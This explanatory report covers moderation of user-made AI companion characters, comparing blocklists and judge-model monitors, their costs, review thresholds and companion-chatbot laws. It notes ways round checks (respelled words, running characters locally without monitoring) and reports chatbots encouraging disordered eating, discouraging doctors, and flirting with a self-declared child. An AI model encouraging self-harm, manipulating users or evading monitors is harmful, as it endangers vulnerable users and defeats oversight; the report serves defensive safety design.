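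A better rule would depend on whether the character is encouraging something the user might actually do. This is usually a guess, because a user who writes "I haven't eaten since yesterday" may mean themselves or a starving castaway in the story, and some users probably mean both.

A judge model that misses coded language may also miss a character's approval of what it describes. Many of the forum questions collected by Wang and colleagues contained community jargon that should have warned the tested models that the writer was vulnerable. Yet the models gave high-risk replies about twice as often when they saw only the question as when they also saw a user profile, and 70% of the profiles openly indicated an eating disorder.

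A monitor has access to the surrounding conversation, which helped models interpret obscure messages in experiments by Okatsu and colleagues. Users may also see little need for coded language in a private chat, since the model responds to ordinary words. They might start using it if they learned that certain words ended the conversation, just as people changed how they wrote tags after Instagram's block.

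### Private chats and ignored flags

People tell companion characters things they would not post in public, and monitoring requires software, and sometimes staff, to read those messages. A running score lets the platform store less, because each update needs only the previous score and the new exchange. But a stored score can itself reveal that someone has been discussing self-harm.

A platform can't monitor characters that people run on their own computers. Liao and colleagues note that open-source programs such as SillyTavern let users combine a character description with a model they host themselves. If a platform deletes a character, anyone who saved its description can continue the chat in such a program without monitoring.

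Even on the platform, moderators may not get to a correctly flagged chat. In 2025, Character.AI reported having 16 moderators. At two minutes per chat, they could review 3,840 flagged chats in an eight-hour day. At the error rate above, 10,000 harmless chats of 100 replies each would produce about 3,940 false alarms, which alone are more than the moderators could review in a day.

Automatic responses are faster but can be too weak. A helpline pop-up appears on the user's screen but may not change the prompt. If the software leaves the harmful reply in the chat history, the model continues from it. In the earlier example with Mira, one harmful reply raised the risk of another from 40% to 70%, and a pop-up alone would leave the risk at 70% unless the user changed the subject or stopped chatting.

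## What each check catches, what it costs and what the law asks for

A platform that replaces its blocklist with a language model may still check only persona descriptions. How a check interprets text and which text it examines are independent choices, so there are four basic kinds of check.

| | Matches words | Interprets meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Persona description | Blocklist at creation | Text classifier or language model at creation |
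| Generated replies | Blocklist on each reply | Judge model that sees the conversation |

### Five characters and four checks

Suppose again that a platform forbids characters to encourage the made-up activity "flanter". Its blocklist contains that word and some violent ones, such as "torture". Five creators submit characters:

- Flanter Coach: "I'll push you to flanter every day."
- Phlanter Coach: "I'll push you to phlanter every day."
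- Sam: "A loving boyfriend who is always there for you." When users say they have started to flanter, Sam is proud of them and says a doctor wouldn't understand.
- King Corvin: "A cruel king who tortures his prisoners." He threatens people in stories but never encourages users to do anything real.
- Robin: "I gave up flanter, and I can help you stop too."

The platform should stop the first three and leave the king and Robin alone.

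| Character | Description, words | Description, meaning | Replies, words | Replies, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanter Coach | Blocks | Blocks | Catches replies with the word | Catches encouragement |
| Phlanter Coach | Passes without normalization | Usually blocks | Misses copied respellings | Catches encouragement |
| Sam | Passes | Passes | Passes most harmful replies | Can catch harmful replies |
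| King Corvin | Wrongly blocks | Passes if the policy allows dark fiction | Many false alarms | Some false alarms |
| Robin | Wrongly blocks | Usually passes | Many false alarms | Usually passes |

Interpreting the description better fixes most of the mistakes about the respelled coach, the king and Robin, but it doesn't help with Sam. A blocklist on replies doesn't help much either, because "I'm proud of you" contains no forbidden word, and only the judge model has a good chance of catching Sam.

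The last column is optimistic because judge models make many mistakes on real companion chats. Theoretical work also shows that, under common cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no filter much weaker than the model can tell apart from harmless ones.

Companies combine these checks in different ways. eSafety asked four of them what they did between July and September 2025. Character.AI reported using blocklists and classifiers on users' messages, and classifiers on the replies of all its models. Nomi blocked certain keywords and descriptions when users created companions, to prevent companions that looked like children, but it checked the replies of only some models. Chub AI didn't check replies and relied on choosing models it thought less likely to produce adult content.

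eSafety didn't test these answers. It also asked how often each tool made mistakes, and none of the companies gave a usable set of figures. Chub AI had none, Nomi no longer recorded them, Chai called its error rates high, medium or low, and Character.AI said its methods didn't produce that kind of number. So there is no public basis for comparing the accuracy of the checks that these companies actually use.

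### What the checks cost

A description check runs once per save, and a reply check runs on every message. At about four characters per token, the longest persona description Character.AI allows is about 9,200 tokens. A reply check that covers the last ten messages might process 500. If a language model costs $0.10 per million input tokens (an invented price), the description check would cost about $0.0009 per save and the reply check about $0.00005 per message.

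| What the model checks | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One description of maximum length | 9,200 | $0.0009 |
| One reply with its context | 500 | $0.00005 |
| Every reply of a median character | 183,000 | $0.02 |
| Every reply of a typical top character | 7.2 billion | $720 |

The last two rows use the interaction counts from Kieserman and colleagues and assume that half of those messages were replies. At this price, checking 100,000 new descriptions in a day would cost at most $92. Each reply check is cheap, but the total cost grows with traffic, and it grows faster if the model rereads the whole conversation each time. In a chat of 100 exchanges with 100 tokens each, the model would read about 505,000 tokens, ten times as many as with the ten-message window. Reusing earlier computation can reduce this. A blocklist costs almost nothing, whether it checks descriptions or replies.

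A creator who has spent an hour writing a persona description will hardly notice a five-second check on it, but the same delay before every reply would disrupt a user's conversation. Platforms therefore have a reason to monitor conversations with small, fast models, even when larger ones are more accurate.

Checking persona descriptions is less intrusive than monitoring what users say in private, because creators usually write the descriptions for other people to read. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that detecting suicidal thoughts may require a company to process and keep sensitive mental health information, which could conflict with its privacy obligations.

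Creators bear most of the burden of description filters. Robin's creator would have to work out why a recovery character was rejected, then describe recovery without naming what people are recovering from. Monitoring doesn't interfere with writing, but it can penalize creators for conversations they never saw. If the platform removed Sam because of its replies, the creator could fairly ask for the evidence, and the platform couldn't show it without revealing other people's chats. Hostile users could also provoke a character to get it removed.

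### Why keep description filters

A description filter can act before anyone talks to the character, but a monitor has to wait for a bad reply, or several if it uses a running score. Profiles can also do harm without any conversation, because people see names and taglines while browsing.

Sometimes the persona description is itself the violation. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the BBC found characters impersonating Brianna Ghey, a murdered British teenager, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14 after viewing self-harm material online. Such a character can hurt a family even if it talks politely, so a filter only needs to recognize whom it impersonates, without predicting its behavior.

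Another character Nolan mentions, "Bestie Epstein", was modeled on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had over 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting after a reporter claimed to be a child. The name alone should have prompted a review, and checking it would have taken far less work than monitoring 3,000 conversations.

A filter can also make a character harder to find instead of blocking it. Chai told eSafety that when its classifiers flagged a character as inappropriate for children, it removed the character from its public discovery feed and default search. When under-18s could still chat on Character.AI, it offered them a narrower set of characters. If a flag is wrong, the creator loses some of the audience but keeps the character, so weaker evidence, such as personality traits, can be enough to justify the flag.

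Creators may respond by respelling names or writing vaguer descriptions, as Instagram users respelled tags. Newcomers would then have more trouble finding those characters. That would still be useful if Gerrard is right that search restrictions mainly protect people who are curious about a community but not yet part of it.

### Sending a character back for review

A platform can use the cheaper check, on persona descriptions, to decide which chatbots' conversations to check. It can then reconsider a description based on what it finds in the conversations.

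1. When a creator saves a character, the platform checks every field and blocks only clear violations. The remaining descriptions get a risk score.
2. The score determines whether the character appears in search and how closely the platform monitors its chats.
3. A monitor checks replies together with the user's messages. If it finds a harmful reply, the platform replaces it, in the chat history as well as on the screen.
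4. The platform counts how many of each character's chats the monitor flags. If the share is unusually high for that kind of character, the platform hides the character from search and sends it for review.
5. A reviewer compares the full definition with the flagged replies. If the definition caused the problem, the creator has to change it. If many unrelated characters fail in the same way, the platform has to fix its model.

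The fourth step needs a threshold that allows for chance. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats, each independently, and flags 10% of chats with a seriously harmful character. The results after 50 chats would be as follows.

| Flags needed for review | Harmless characters sent to review | Harmful characters sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 97% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 75% |

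With 100,000 harmless characters, a threshold of two would send about 8,900 to review, and a threshold of four would send about 160. The platform could use the lower threshold for characters with suspicious descriptions and the higher one for the rest. It should also count each user only once, so that one hostile user can't trigger a review alone.

This design would catch Sam only after several users had received harmful replies, unless simulated conversations before publication revealed the problem. The process should start again after a model update.

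### Safety and believable fiction

Some characters are supposed to be unpleasant. In presenting their benchmark, Wei and colleagues argued that platforms have to trade safety against authentic characters and creative freedom. In their example, a user who feels suicidal talks to Asuka, a sharp-tongued anime character. A strictly trained model refuses in the voice of a generic assistant, which breaks the character. A strict filter shows only "Content Blocked", which confuses the user. With no safeguards, Asuka tells the user to go ahead, which suits the character but could be deadly.

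Asuka could also rudely order the user to call someone right now. That would keep her voice while changing what she encourages. Models seem capable of this, since they already tend to reproduce a villain's manner without the motive. But a user in danger may need a clear message from outside the story, which would be worth giving even if it ruins the scene.

Wei and colleagues propose that, for ordinary fiction, platforms document each character's safety and let users select the level they want. This could warn someone who expects comfort from Sam. It would do little to protect people looking for a harsh diet coach, because they could use this information to find one.

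Measuring emotion is a poor way to tell dangerous conversations from dark stories. Chai told eSafety that it avoided sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, because it considered the method technically unsuitable for fiction. It said it classified the user's intent instead. A tragic battle scene can be entirely negative but harmless, and a conversation may sound cheerful when a user is proud of skipping dinner and the companion congratulates them. eSafety views sentiment analysis more favorably and argues that suitably trained language models can also recognize intent and coded language, but such models would then be useful because they recognize intent rather than mood.

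### What the law requires

The main rules in California, New York, the United Kingdom and Australia mostly apply to conversations or the whole service, not to persona descriptions.

| Place | Rule | In force | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243 | January 2026 | Users' messages and chatbot replies about suicide or self-harm |
| California | Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Design and testing of services open to children |
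| New York | Article 47 | November 2025 | Users' messages about suicide or self-harm |
| New York | S. 9051-B | January 2027 | Chatbot behavior toward minors |
| UK | Online Safety Act | Already in force | Content from users, including text from their chatbots |
| Australia | Age-Restricted Material Codes | March 2026 | Children's access to harmful material and conversations |

California's *SB243* requires companies to have a protocol for preventing replies that contain suicide or self-harm content, and to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. The clause doesn't mention eating disorders. A separate provision requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filtering won't be enough. In 2025, Character.AI told eSafety that it used a list of terms to decide when to direct users to help. Under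 ZwillGen's reading, a company that still relied on such a list alone would risk violating the California law.

Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Under the law, companies that admit children will have to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified chatbot before releasing it (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must consider physical and severe psychological harm, a category broad enough to include disordered eating. If each user-made character counted as a new chatbot, Character.AI would have needed over 100,000 assessments a day at the rate users were making characters in 2024, so companies will presumably assess the underlying system.

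The law also requires companies to respond to credible, imminent threats of suicide or self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that they must alert parents, but Eichen and Leong, in a more detailed account, write that they can instead give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Independent auditors will check compliance, but their reports will be confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The audits therefore may not provide the missing public error rates.

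New York's rules are closer to the harms that journalists found in eating-disorder characters. The older law, New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to help. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) goes much further for minors, prohibiting features that "at any point" during an interaction generate replies that promote disordered eating or encourage a child to keep secrets or avoid professional help. A good persona description is therefore no defense if Sam tells a child not to see a doctor. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

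The same law forbids replies to minors that suggest the chatbot is a living human character or has a personal relationship with the user. A platform could enforce much of this with a description filter, since a description like "a loving boyfriend" already names the forbidden role. But these clauses also seem to cover King Corvin and most other human characters, however harmless. Another clause restricts the use of health information from earlier sessions and has no exception for safety, so keeping a child's running score from one day to the next could be legally risky.

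Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories in New York's ban are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

In the UK, whether the law covers a chatbot can depend on who made it. According to DataGuidance, Ofcom, the online safety regulator, wrote to companies in November 2024 that text from user-made chatbots available to other users counts as user-generated content. A public persona description is also text that one user shares with others, so the Online Safety Act presumably covers both the description and the replies. But Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* noted in December 2025 that the Act left out some chatbots. CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow,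 argues that Parliament designed the Act to stop harmful content from spreading, not to address what a chatbot generates for one person. As the Act stood then, it could cover a boyfriend character written by a user but not a nearly identical one written by the company.

Australia's online safety codes apply directly to chatbots and AI companions. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* lists self-harm and disordered eating among the material the codes protect children from. The codes also aim to prevent sexually explicit conversations with minors and conversations that encourage self-harm or suicide. eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

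### Keeping minors out

Excluding minors is often the simplest way to comply. According to Eichen and Leong, a company that identifies and excludes them has to meet only the age-check requirements of Adam's Law and publish how it does so. New York's ban doesn't apply to users the company has confirmed as adults by an approved method. In both states, asking users their age isn't enough to confirm that they are adults.

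Character.AI chose this approach before either law passed. Nolan reported that in the weeks before its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s took effect, the company limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in steps. It cited questions from regulators and introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Other companies restricted access more broadly. Chub AI withdrew from Australia after eSafety's inquiry, and Chai stopped offering free access there.

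An access restriction works even when every filter fails, because a child who can't open Sam can't get Sam's advice. It also keeps children from characters that are harmless or helpful. It depends on the age check, and eSafety found that none of the four companies had a robust one in the period it examined.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but worried about privacy and how teenagers would be affected by suddenly losing companions they depended on. She also objected that the company had kept the features that make both adults and children dependent. An adult with an eating disorder can still chat with a comforting boyfriend character on Character.AI, and New York's new ban on promoting disordered eating doesn't cover that conversation.
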